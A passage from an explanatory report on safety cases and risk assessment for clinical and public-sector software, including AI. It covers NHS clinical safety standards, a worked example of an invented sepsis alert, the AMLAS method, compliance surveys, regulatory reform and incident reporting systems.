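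One hazard in the log for shared patient records is that another connected system sends wrong patient data. The NHS report puts this hazard outside the scope of the company that makes the connecting software and notes it for the health organization only. Adding data from local authorities had raised the risk to level 3 on a scale of 5. Another hazard is that someone uses the records for a purpose the safety case doesn't cover.

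National approval does not transfer these risks to the approving body. NHS Digital, which used to run the health service's national technology, published a guide for connecting decision-support software to other systems. Its clinical safety group fully endorsed how the guide's developers had managed safety, but stated that the endorsement transferred no risk to the group. The manufacturer and the deploying organization remained responsible.

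For the sepsis alert, the supplier might write that the hospital must announce any change to its laboratory codes. This requirement protects patients only if someone at the hospital reads it and assigns the task to the laboratory manager. Otherwise, each organization could document the risk as the other's responsibility.

### The risk matrix

The NHS report on shared patient records rates risks from 1 to 5 with this matrix.

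| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One death or one permanent, life-changing injury is "major", and more than one of either is "catastrophic". A severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term is "considerable".

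A risk of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the organization must eliminate or reduce it. A risk of 3 is acceptable only when reducing it further is impractical. A risk of 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a risk of 1 needs no more action.

The definitions of likelihood are much vaguer. "Medium" is defined only as "possible", with no period or number of patients. A hospital could ask how likely the alert is to contribute to the death of any one patient and answer "low", which gives a 3. It could also ask how likely the alert is to contribute to a death somewhere in the hospital this year and answer "high", which gives an unacceptable 4.

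The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a way round this. A team can define a level as something likely to happen once a year at one site, or as a range of probabilities. For example, the invented hospital could count harm across all its wards and define "high" as one to twelve cases a year, "medium" as one case every one to ten years, "low" as one every ten to a hundred years, and "very low" as anything rarer.

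### A safety case for the sepsis alert

The hospital's top claim is that version 4.1 of the alert, with a threshold of 30, is acceptably safe as an addition to nurses' four-hourly checks on the adult wards. The hospital then has to explain what "acceptably" means. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing a system with an existing one, following existing standards, or consulting people who understand the setting. The hospital chooses a comparison and requires that patients be no worse off than they would be without the alert.

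The 160 patients a year whose sepsis the alert misses are worse off than before only if nurses see no warning and check them less carefully. The hospital therefore needs evidence of how carefully nurses check patients when there is no alert, as well as evidence about its software.

| Hazard | Causes | Controls | Evidence | Risk before controls | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
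| Missed case: a patient dies after staff take the lack of a warning as reassurance | Score stays below 30; data missing; laboratory code changed | Four-hourly checks continue; laboratory announces code changes; analyst compares daily warnings with the usual number | Test on last year's patients; audit of nurses' checks before and after launch | Major, high: 4 | Major, medium: 3 |
| False alarm: a patient without sepsis gets antibiotics and has a severe allergic reaction | Another illness raises the score; data entered for the wrong patient | Doctor examines the patient before prescribing; prescribing software checks allergies | Review of 100 prescriptions that followed a warning | Considerable, high: 3 | Considerable, low: 2 |
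| Delayed alert: a patient dies because the warning and treatment come late | Slow blood tests; scoring software stops | Laboratory tests urgent samples first; alarm sounds if scoring stops for 30 minutes | Times in the computer logs; trial in which engineers stop the software | Major, medium: 3 | Major, low: 3 |

The controls for delayed alerts leave the rating at 3, even if they reduce deaths from one every five years to one every fifty. The matrix is too coarse to show a tenfold improvement, so the hospital should record its estimates next to the ratings.

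The residual risk of a missed case is also 3, so the hospital has to show that reducing it further is impractical. An obvious step would be to lower the threshold from 30 to 20, which would catch 80 more patients a year but add about four false alarms a day. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to check each one, the whole hospital would have about an hour of extra work a day, which is practical.

The hospital's better objection is that with so many false alarms, nurses might start dismissing every warning. This is a prediction about its staff, so the hospital would need to support it, perhaps with a month's trial on two wards. Without such evidence, the clinical safety officer should not accept the claim.

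### How one report defeats an assumption

The hospital's safety case includes an assumption that the score ignores any blood result that has not come back, so a missing result cannot make a sick patient look well. This is true of version 4.1, but version 4.2, which the hospital installed on 3 March, treats a missing result as normal. The nurse reported that a 71-year-old man's antibiotics came two hours late. That report disproves the assumption once an analyst finds that version 4.1 would have triggered a warning for him.

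The top claim was about version 4.1, so the hospital has had no safety case for the software it has been using since 3 March. It should return to version 4.1 if it can, or have nurses make extra checks on every patient waiting for a blood count.

The hospital also needs to review its evidence. The test on last year's patients measured how many cases version 4.1 caught, so the hospital has to repeat it with version 4.2. The log times are still accurate, but they support less than the hospital thought. The man's result arrived at 3.50 a.m. and the warning appeared at 4 a.m., within the 15-minute limit. But the harmful delay came before the result arrived, when the old version would already have warned the nurse.

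The ratings change too. The hospital had thought about one missed patient at a time, but this fault affects everyone whose blood count is late. It could kill several people before anyone noticed, which makes it catastrophic. Even if such a fault is unlikely, it rates a 4 on the matrix, which is unacceptable. The hospital could require the supplier to describe every change in how the software handles missing data. It could also test each new version on invented patients, some with missing results, before installing it. If these controls make the likelihood very low, the residual risk is 3.

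The nurse also reported that she had taken the lack of a warning as reassuring. This undermines a more important assumption, that nurses would check patients as carefully as before. The audit might have missed the problem, because she did check the man on time, but the lack of a warning affected how she interpreted what she saw. One possible control is to show "not enough data" instead of a blank screen, and the hospital should test whether nurses then act differently.

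Finally, the hospital has to tell the supplier, whose own hazard log is now wrong. NHS England also advises raising such incidents with the responsible commissioner and through the national reporting service.

### What a learned model adds

A reviewer cannot read a learned model's rules individually, so the model's safety case depends more heavily on data and tests. NHS England considers current standards inadequate for addressing the risks of AI. AMLAS, the York method, partly fills this gap. It has six stages: defining the model's role, writing its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If a later stage exposes a problem, the team returns to an earlier one.

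To write the requirements, the team turns a clinical aim into a measurable target. "Warn staff early enough" might become "catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at least two hours before staff would otherwise start treatment". A single accuracy figure is not enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70, which is worse than reading it as 30. The team also needs requirements for robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For instance, a sepsis alert must still work when blood counts are missing.

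AMLAS includes checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the sepsis alert, relevant data would come from hospitals with similar patients and equipment. Complete data would include night shifts and late blood results. Accuracy depends partly on who decided which past patients had sepsis. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when researchers used labels that three specialists had agreed through discussion, instead of the same specialists' majority vote.

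Balance concerns who is in the data. DeepMind, an AI company, built a model to detect acute kidney failure from data in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were men. Its impressive overall accuracy is therefore very little evidence of how well it works for women. A safety case needs a separate claim for each group for which the model might perform differently. These should include age groups, because in tests the Epic sepsis model missed far more cases in young adults than in older patients. If a hospital has had only 20 young patients with sepsis, it can't support a precise claim about them and should say so in the safety case.

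The team also has to keep the test data away from the people who train the model. Otherwise they may adjust the model, even unintentionally, until it does well on the test. A hospital that buys an alert may never see the training data, but it can test the finished product on its own past patients.

Drift can make a sound safety case out of date even if the software hasn't changed. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care and were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which changed with the number of free beds. A hospital can deal with this by attaching a condition to the claim, for example that the alert must catch at least 50 per cent of cases in each three-month check. If it catches fewer, the claim fails and the suspension rule applies.

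Retraining gives the hospital a new model, even though the name on the screen stays the same, so the old test results no longer describe the model in use.

Building a safety case takes a lot of work, even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for software that helps a car brake for pedestrians, explains that the AMLAS process produces 34 items of evidence. A small benefits office could not write that much without help from its supplier.

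AMLAS also covers only the learned component and assumes that someone else has correctly worked out what the whole system needs to be safe. Hawkins and colleagues do tell teams to consider human oversight and automation bias when they set the requirements. But *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that such methods do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together. A test of the model alone would miss, for example, the nurse who relaxed because no warning appeared.

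More recent work tries to cover more of the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by John McDermid and other York researchers, argues for safety cases that cover the whole system and its setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites it. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a plan to start with the clinical hazards and derive requirements for both the model and its screen. The researchers will then use a simulation, separate from live calls, to measure users' workload and how quickly they recognize a problem and act on it.

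### AMLAS and the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a real sepsis model in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Their model, the AI Clinician, is research software that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients in intensive care. Because it advises on treatment, its hazards differ from those of an alert.

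The researchers used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four dangerous decisions, including giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose pressure was already high. They then looked for these decisions in 984,269 data points from hospital records. Clinicians had made 21,489 of them, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for each dangerous decision, its total fell to 18,929, which was 12 per cent below the clinicians' total.

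This study demonstrates well how a hazard analysis can change a model, but it is fairly weak evidence of safety. The researchers penalized four kinds of decision and then counted the same four kinds in the training data, so a danger nobody had thought of would not appear in the count. Some of the clinicians' "dangerous" decisions may also have been reasonable. The clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. No patient received treatment on the software's advice during the study.

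### Explanations as evidence

Gigiu (2025), a nurse and independent researcher, argues in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that DCB0129 and DCB0160 assume predictable software and do not define how to document a model's reasoning. Gigiu proposes that NHS safety cases also include, as evidence, estimates of how much each input contributed to a model's score. These would go into the existing documents at five points, from the first search for hazards to monitoring after launch, so hospitals would not need new forms.

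The paper illustrates the idea with a sepsis warning system. An analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to breathing rate and lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. The model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team enters this in the hazard log, retrains the model, and checks that individual predictions now make clinical sense. After launch, the team watches for changes in which inputs matter most.

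The example is simulated, so it shows where the evidence would go in the documents, but not whether it would prevent any harm. The explanations could also mislead. A model may rely heavily on age because older patients do get sepsis more often, and a model with a sensible-looking list of inputs can still miss half the cases. Gigiu accepts that explanations can only support other tests. They are probably most useful for finding hazards, since a strange explanation gives the team something specific to investigate.

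Gigiu also describes AI as software that can give different outputs for identical inputs. This is a problem with some chat tools, but a sepsis score with fixed weights usually gives the same answer every time. It is harder to establish whether that answer is right for patients unlike those in the training data.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had led the preparation of the fleet's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, concluded that this work should have found the design flaws that made such a fire possible. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the safety case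 became a paperwork exercise.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away anything else. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complains that there is little careful evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

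This could easily happen with the sepsis alert. The hospital has already paid for the software, and the clinical safety officer's colleagues want to switch it on. A test on last year's patients gives a respectable result. Everyone involved is honest, but they have little reason to spend another week checking what the software does when a blood count is missing.

One safeguard is to have someone independent review the safety case. A doctor from another hospital, for example, is under no pressure to meet the launch date and may ask questions that the project team stopped asking months ago. The reviewer also needs time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse approval. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the work without checking it properly.

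Another reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides standard forms for recording defeaters and for judging how much confidence the evidence deserves. The team behind it held two workshops to look for defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, and with outside experts from the United States and Germany. This answers much of Leveson's objection, because participants succeed by finding a flaw. It doesn't answer her question about accidents, since finding more flaws on paper doesn't necessarily prevent deaths.

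Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He thought they should come from the people who run the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

The hospital could hold a defeater workshop in an afternoon. Each participant would write an imaginary incident report that, if true, would force the hospital to withdraw its safety case, and the team would check whether the event could happen. A nurse who has waited for a late blood count at 3 a.m. might well think of the fault in version 4.2 before it harmed a patient. Any report that the team cannot rule out should stay in the hazard log as an open doubt, with a named person who must resolve it before launch.

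## Whether safety cases are written and kept up to date

A defeater workshop is useful only if a hospital has a safety case to challenge. Until 2025, nobody had counted how many health software systems in use in England had the documents that the two clinical risk standards require.

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues published the first count in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. In February and March 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in England. These were hospital and ambulance trusts and integrated care boards, which plan local health services. They asked each organization how many health software systems it used, and how many had a safety case report from the manufacturer, the organization itself, or both.

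### What the organizations reported

Of the 239 organizations, 204 replied and 178 gave a number of systems. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product used by fifty hospitals fifty times. Deployments are the right unit because each hospital needs its own safety case under DCB0160.

| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer's and organization's own | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
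| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Organization's own only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some organizations answered only some of the questions. The researchers also estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance, assuming that the organizations which gave no details are much like the rest. Those organizations may well be worse at documenting assurance, since some said they had no central register of their clinical systems.

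The median organization had both documents for 25.6 per cent of its systems. The share for all deployments is lower, so organizations with long lists of systems tended to do worse. Large trusts may have more work than they can manage, but some organizations had short lists because they counted very little. One said that only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) fell under the standards. Three trusts reported three systems each, while the longest list had 1,115. An honest inventory can therefore make a trust look worse, much as training staff to report incidents can make a hospital look more dangerous.

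Thirteen organizations said all their systems had both documents. Eight were integrated care boards, which typically use only a few systems, but one was a trust with 50.

### What a missing document means

The study measured paperwork rather than harm. It covered all health software, so a tool for booking appointments and an AI model that reads scans each count as one deployment. The researchers had no data on how complex or widely used each system was. Nobody can work out from these figures how many AI systems lack a safety case.

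Some of the missing assessments may exist. One organization wrote that suppliers should provide their DCB0129 documents by default, but that it did not record them. Even if the documents exist, a nurse or safety officer who cannot find them cannot check the safety argument.

Older software accounts for part of the gap. In October 2024 a national council of clinical safety officers argued that systems that had run for many years without trouble probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and point to faults that went unnoticed for years. The QRISK2 errors lasted seven years, and a fault in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years. Long use exposes faults that staff can see, such as a screen that freezes, but it is poor evidence that a score is accurate, because nobody using the system would notice a slight error.

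The figure of 17.3 per cent is also a poor measure of quality. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that were barely altered templates, cases copied whole from another organization, and cases that nobody revised after the software changed, but they did not count these. The invented hospital would have reported its sepsis alert as fully assured because it had a safety case for version 4.1, even while it was running version 4.2. The share of deployments with a documented and current safety case is therefore probably below 17.3 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

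One organization replied that it reviews its older systems only after a serious incident or when they are developed further. Another started its safety process in 2022 and applies it only to new systems and upgrades. The researchers doubt that any system installed since 2012 has gone without an update, so most of these systems should have come up for review by now.

The study left out family doctors' practices and social care. Its lead author sells clinical safety services, so he stands to gain if hospitals worry about these results. This conflict of interest is less of a concern because the organizations supplied the figures themselves and had no obvious reason to understate their compliance.

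### One safety officer for eighty systems

The same researchers went back to the replies to find out why compliance was so low, and published the results in the journal BMJ Innovations in August 2026. According to its publisher, BMJ Group, they analysed the comments that organizations had added and some unpublished figures on clinical safety officers' hours. The new paper's totals, 211 replies and 14,848 systems, differ slightly from those in the first paper, but the shares are the same.

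The average trust had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. The average trust in the first study had 107 systems, so each full-time officer would be responsible for about 82. With 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days for each system. That may be enough to review a small change to a booking tool, but a sepsis alert needs a hazard workshop, a hazard log, tests and a report.

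The real figure is probably even lower. Officers usually had other duties, and 22 organizations could not say how much time anyone spent on the standards. Eleven had made the role part of a senior post, such as chief nurse. A chief nurse has the authority to delay a launch but rarely has time to read the supplier's hazard log. Training is also short, typically 9 to 12 hours, according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

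The follow-up names four causes of low compliance: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective procedures, and treating the safety officer's job as an extra. The researchers think these reinforce one another. For example, if a trust has no register of its software, it cannot tell its safety officer which systems lack a safety case, and an officer with half a day a week for the job will not have time to compile the register.

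These explanations come from what organizations chose to write in reply to a legal request. The researchers did not interview anyone, so they can identify likely causes but cannot say which matters most.

They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health and care providers, to enforce the standards. They also propose a proper career path for safety officers and a way for hospitals to share information about common hazards. Sharing would save a lot of work, though each hospital would still have to check the hazards against its own wards.

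### The review of the standards

NHS England was already reviewing both standards. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. Every group wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Participants asked for tiers like those for medical devices, with stricter requirements for high-risk systems and more flexibility for the rest. They found gaps in the standards' coverage of AI, monitoring after launch and systems that exchange data, and they thought the current ways of ensuring compliance were insufficient.

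Many of these people work with the standards for a living, so it is not surprising that they support keeping them. Their complaint about compliance carries more weight because it matches what the trusts themselves reported.

A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, mainly for people who already knew the standards. NHS England wants the new versions to reflect AI that supports clinical decisions, voice recognition and systems that share data between organizations. It also wants them to fit better with newer rules on medical devices. Next it will publish a report on the responses, with its proposed approach to revising the standards. It may release better guidance and templates before then.

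When the standards first appeared, suppliers designed, built and delivered a product in sequence, but many now release small changes continuously. A hospital cannot rewrite its safety case every fortnight, yet even a small change can invalidate it, as version 4.2 of the sepsis alert did. The revised standards will need to distinguish changes that require new evidence from those that do not.

The legal force of the standards may change too. Oskrochi and colleagues call compliance a legal requirement, but NHS England says the present duty is only to "have regard to" the standards. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England says future revisions are likely to use these powers, but the current versions remain under the "have regard" wording. A stronger duty will achieve little unless somebody monitors compliance.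 No central body does so at present, and a hospital that ignores the standards may not be challenged until a patient sues.

### The National Commission on AI in healthcare

In September 2025 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, instead of reliance on a single approval. New models could start under close supervision, and the public could look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.

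Two of the recommendations could help hospitals keep their safety cases current. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes the first, a change control plan that sets out in advance what a manufacturer may alter and within what limits. If the maker of the sepsis alert had such a plan, it might cover small adjustments to the score but not a new way of treating missing blood results. The hospital would then have some warning that an update needed a new review.

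The second is for contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the health-care provider must each deliver. That would make it harder for either side to record a risk as the other's problem. The Commission worries that frontline staff are otherwise "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

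The Commission also wants clearer routes for reporting problems. Britain already has the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected problem with a medicine or device to the MHRA. But many clinicians did not know it covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarizes 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This does not change the law yet. *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed implementation plan by spring 2027, and that a working group of regulators and health bodies will try to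 clarify who is responsible for what. According to the Health Research Authority, the MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing how to regulate AI devices, and this phase will focus on monitoring products after they reach the market.

Much of this programme concerns medical devices, but plenty of hospital software is not classed as a medical device. According to HTN, a tool that only transcribes or summarizes consultations for a clinician to review falls outside the current device rules. For such tools, the hospital's own safety case may be the main check. The same few safety officers would have to write it and respond to the extra monitoring data that manufacturers send. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills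 to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### Impact assessments for benefits and city services

The clinical standards apply to health and adult social care, so the invented city's housing-benefit score would fall outside them. Governments tend to ask agencies making such decisions for an impact assessment. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires one from federal departments, and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require one from public bodies that use certain high-risk systems, including those used to decide who gets essential benefits.

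| | NHS deployer's safety case | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | EU fundamental rights impact assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the deployer must set out | Why the remaining risk to patients is acceptable, with evidence | Answers to a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the safeguards, which produce an impact level from I to IV | How it will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if harm occurs |
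| Who checks it | The deployer's own clinical safety officer | The department, which must publish the result; peer reviewers as well from level II | The deployer, which must notify the market surveillance authority of the result |
| What forces an update | A change to the system or a safety incident | A change in what the system does or covers, and scheduled reviews | The deployer's own view that something in the assessment has changed |

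The Canadian assessment produces a score. Answers to questions about a decision's effects add points, and a department with enough safeguards has its score reduced by 15 per cent. The resulting level determines the department's other obligations, such as how fully it must explain decisions and how closely people must be involved in them. Sorting hundreds of systems this way takes little effort and directs attention to the worst. But a department can truthfully answer that it has a process for testing its data, even if no test included a yearly bonus. In a safety case, it would have to show that the tests supported a particular claim about income.

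The EU assessment comes closer to a hazard log, because the deployer has to describe specific risks and its response to them. However, the deployer does not have to show that the response works. The invented city could accurately write that a reviewer checks every recommendation without mentioning that she has twelve minutes or that nobody has measured how many errors she catches. The authority receives the assessment but does not have to approve it before the city starts.

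Impact assessments have some advantages over the NHS system. Canadians can read their government's assessments, whereas Oskrochi and colleagues are still asking for a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases. Both assessments also cover unfair treatment and lost rights, which a matrix of injuries and deaths leaves out.

Agencies sometimes publish part of a safety argument under another name. The fairness assessment of the British advances model contains a claim about unfair treatment and evidence for it. But its figures are calculated as if every refusal were correct, so they cannot support a claim that the refusals were right. A safety case would need that claim, because a wrong refusal leaves someone without money.

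### What "acceptably safe" could mean for a benefit

The invented hospital's test was that patients should be no worse off than they would be without the alert. The city could make the same comparison. Of the 800 households reviewed each month, 704 have no overpayment when the software selects them, and 776 would have none if they were selected at random. Households are better off on average with the software, but this doesn't help a household that cannot pay its rent because the software misread a bonus. The city therefore also needs limits on wrong decisions and on how long anyone goes without money.

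The safety case's top claim might be that version 2 of the score is acceptably safe for choosing 800 benefit claims a month for an official to review, because no more than 1 per cent of the resulting decisions are wrong and every household keeps its benefit while it disputes a cut. Two of the hazards could look like this.

| Hazard | Controls | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
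| Wrong cut: the software misreads a household's income and the reviewer approves the result | Warning when income differs widely from the previous month's; 14 days' notice before any cut | Tests on invented households with bonuses, duplicate payroll files and seasonal work; re-checks of decisions from a trial | Six wrong decisions in a monthly check of 200, or one confirmed fault that could affect other households |
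| Unanswered letter: a household with a correct claim does not reply, and the city stops its benefit | Phone call, text message and home visit before any payment stops | Records of each attempt at contact; visits to 100 households that did not reply, to see how many were entitled | Any payment stopped without a recorded visit |

The trial would have to be fairly large. If a second official re-checks 300 decisions and finds none wrong, the city can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. At half an hour each, that is about a month's work for one person. If the official finds one wrong decision, the city needs 473 checks in total to be equally confident.

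Testing the software would not reveal the second hazard, because a letter could go to an old address even if the score were accurate. The hazard is also hard to measure, since people who do not answer the city's letters are unlikely to answer its survey, so the evidence includes home visits.

Severity is harder to rate than in a hospital. Losing £300 may be a nuisance to a household with savings, while one without may miss its rent and end up in court. The city does not know which households have savings, so it should assume the worse case and keep the gap in payments short. The NHS matrix would not help much, because even at an error rate of 1 per cent the city would make eight wrong decisions a month, which is "very high" on any scale designed for deaths.

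The city also needs to justify its limit of 1 per cent. Under the NHS standard, it would have to show that a lower limit is impractical. Its reviewers propose roughly 100 cuts a month, and reviewing each one a second time would take about 50 hours a month, or a third of one person's job. If the second review caught half of the wrong cuts, up to four more households a month would keep their rent money. That would be hard to call impractical, so the city should add the second review and lower its limit. Elected councillors should then decide in public how many wrong cuts are acceptable, because that is a political question that shouldn't be left to the benefits manager.

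The city should also write down that the case expires when a new version of the software is installed, the benefit rules change, or a month passes in which nobody completes the check. If the first page gives the version number and the date of the last check, a reviewer or a claimant's adviser can see at once whether the argument still applies to the software in use.

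## How automated decisions differ from flights and clinical errors

The invented city can keep its safety case up to date only if it learns of errors that contradict the case. Most experience with error reporting comes from aviation and hospitals, where mistakes are often easier to see. A captain who levels off 1,000 feet too low can read the altitude on her instruments, and a controller may notice too. By contrast, a reviewer who approves a wrong benefit cut may never learn of the mistake after closing the file.

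| | Aviation | Patient safety | Hospital AI | Welfare and city systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is harmed | Passengers and crew | The patient | The patient | The claimant or resident, and their household |
| Who can see the failure | Crew and controllers | Staff, and sometimes the patient | Staff can see a strange warning but not a missing one | The claimant sees the loss but rarely the cause |
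| Whether the reporter shares the danger | Pilots and cabin crew do | No | No | No |
| How soon the truth is known | Usually within minutes | Hours to weeks, sometimes never | Hours or days for sepsis, years for a ten-year risk score | Weeks or months, sometimes never |
| How many people one fault affects | One flight for a crew's mistake, many for a design fault | Usually one patient | Potentially every patient the model scores | Potentially every case the system handles |
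| Who holds the technical records | Airline, manufacturer and air traffic control | Hospital | Hospital and provider | Agency and provider |
| Who investigates | Airline and regulator; an independent board after a crash | Hospital; a national body for some cases in England | Hospital and provider; the regulator for medical devices | The agency; sometimes an auditor, ombudsman or court |

These generalizations have exceptions. A mechanic who reports a badly fitted panel will not be on the flight, and a confusing drug label can endanger patients in every hospital that stocks the drug.

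### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tested whether aviation's reporting model would work in hospitals by copying it. In 2000 VA and NASA agreed to set up the Patient Safety Reporting System, and they opened it to VA hospitals nationwide in April 2002. A NASA paper, *Cross Industry Applications of Reporting Model*, described it as a replication of the aviation system that should bring similar benefits.

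Staff could report close calls, injuries and safety ideas, but not crimes. NASA's *What is the PSRS?* describes postage-paid forms at nurses' stations and in staff lounges. NASA then handled each report much as it handles reports from pilots.

Few people used the reporting system. NASA received about 750 reports in fiscal years 2002 through 2007, and never more than 196 in a year, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009). The system cost more than $11 million over that time, or about $15,000 a report.

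Connell's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2011), a briefing by the aviation system's director, lists yearly totals that add up to about 234,000 reports for 2002 to 2007. Connell estimates that about 850,000 people in aviation might report, while VA's health system had the equivalent of 193,000 full-time staff. Aviation still produced far more reports for its size, about 46 a year for every 1,000 potential reporters, compared with fewer than one at VA.

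The inspectors suggested that VA consider closing the system because staff could already use several hotlines. The director of VA's patient safety centre defended it as a safety valve for people who would not report any other way. Such a system can be worth having even if few people use it, but its value depends on how many of the 750 reports contained information new to VA, and the inspectors did not give that number.

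The hotlines were also a poor substitute. Connell (2017) stresses in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that the aviation system is not for whistleblowing or holding people to account. A nurse who wants to describe her own mistake is unlikely to call a line that people use to accuse others.

VA's arrangement with NASA probably ended between 2011 and 2017. Connell included the hospital system in her 2011 briefing but left it out of her 2017 list of systems modelled on the aviation one. The website for NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* still offers the service to hospitals by arrangement, but lists none that use it. The Defense Health Agency (2024) says VA staff now report errors and near misses through a system they share with military hospitals.

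### Why so few staff used it

Poor publicity was part of the problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA hospitals. GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004) found that only 51 per cent knew they could report to NASA. VA had recommended three of the four hospitals as well managed, so staff elsewhere may have known even less.

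A bigger reason is probably that staff had somewhere else to report. By January 2009, VA's own confidential system had collected 427,900 safety reports, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems*. Staff also responded to encouragement from their own managers. At one hospital, staff rarely reported close calls until leaders told them that safety was a priority and started rewarding reports. They filed 240 in the next six months, more than NASA received from all of VA in any year from 2002 to 2007.

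Local reporting may not warn other sites, though. A VA nurse reached into a drawer for liquid Tylenol, a mild painkiller, and found a similar container of potassium chloride concentrate, which can kill. She reported it and received a gift certificate for the cafeteria. A poster went up to warn her colleagues, but she wondered whether anyone had told other hospitals.

NASA also had less to offer a nurse than a pilot. A pilot can use her returned strip to avoid a fine or suspension, but NASA's description of the hospital system mentions no such benefit. Pilots may not need to contact NASA themselves, since 76 per cent of aviation reports in the first eight months of 2010 reached NASA through reporting programmes such as those at airlines. VA staff had to know about a second system and choose to use it.

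The US Federal Railroad Administration asked NASA to run a confidential incident reporting system for railways. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of nine safety-critical industries, reports that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part and that some withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Confidential reporting has spread further within aviation. In 2017, Connell counted similar systems in 12 other countries, although the count does not show how well they work.

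Another NASA paper, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, partly credits the aviation system's success to an advisory committee that represented the whole industry. The invented city should therefore involve its reviewers in designing an internal system. If its eight reviewers contacted an outside body as rarely as VA staff contacted NASA, that body would receive its first report after nearly two centuries. If several cities later set up an outside body, the city can forward its internal reports.

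### What the city would have to change

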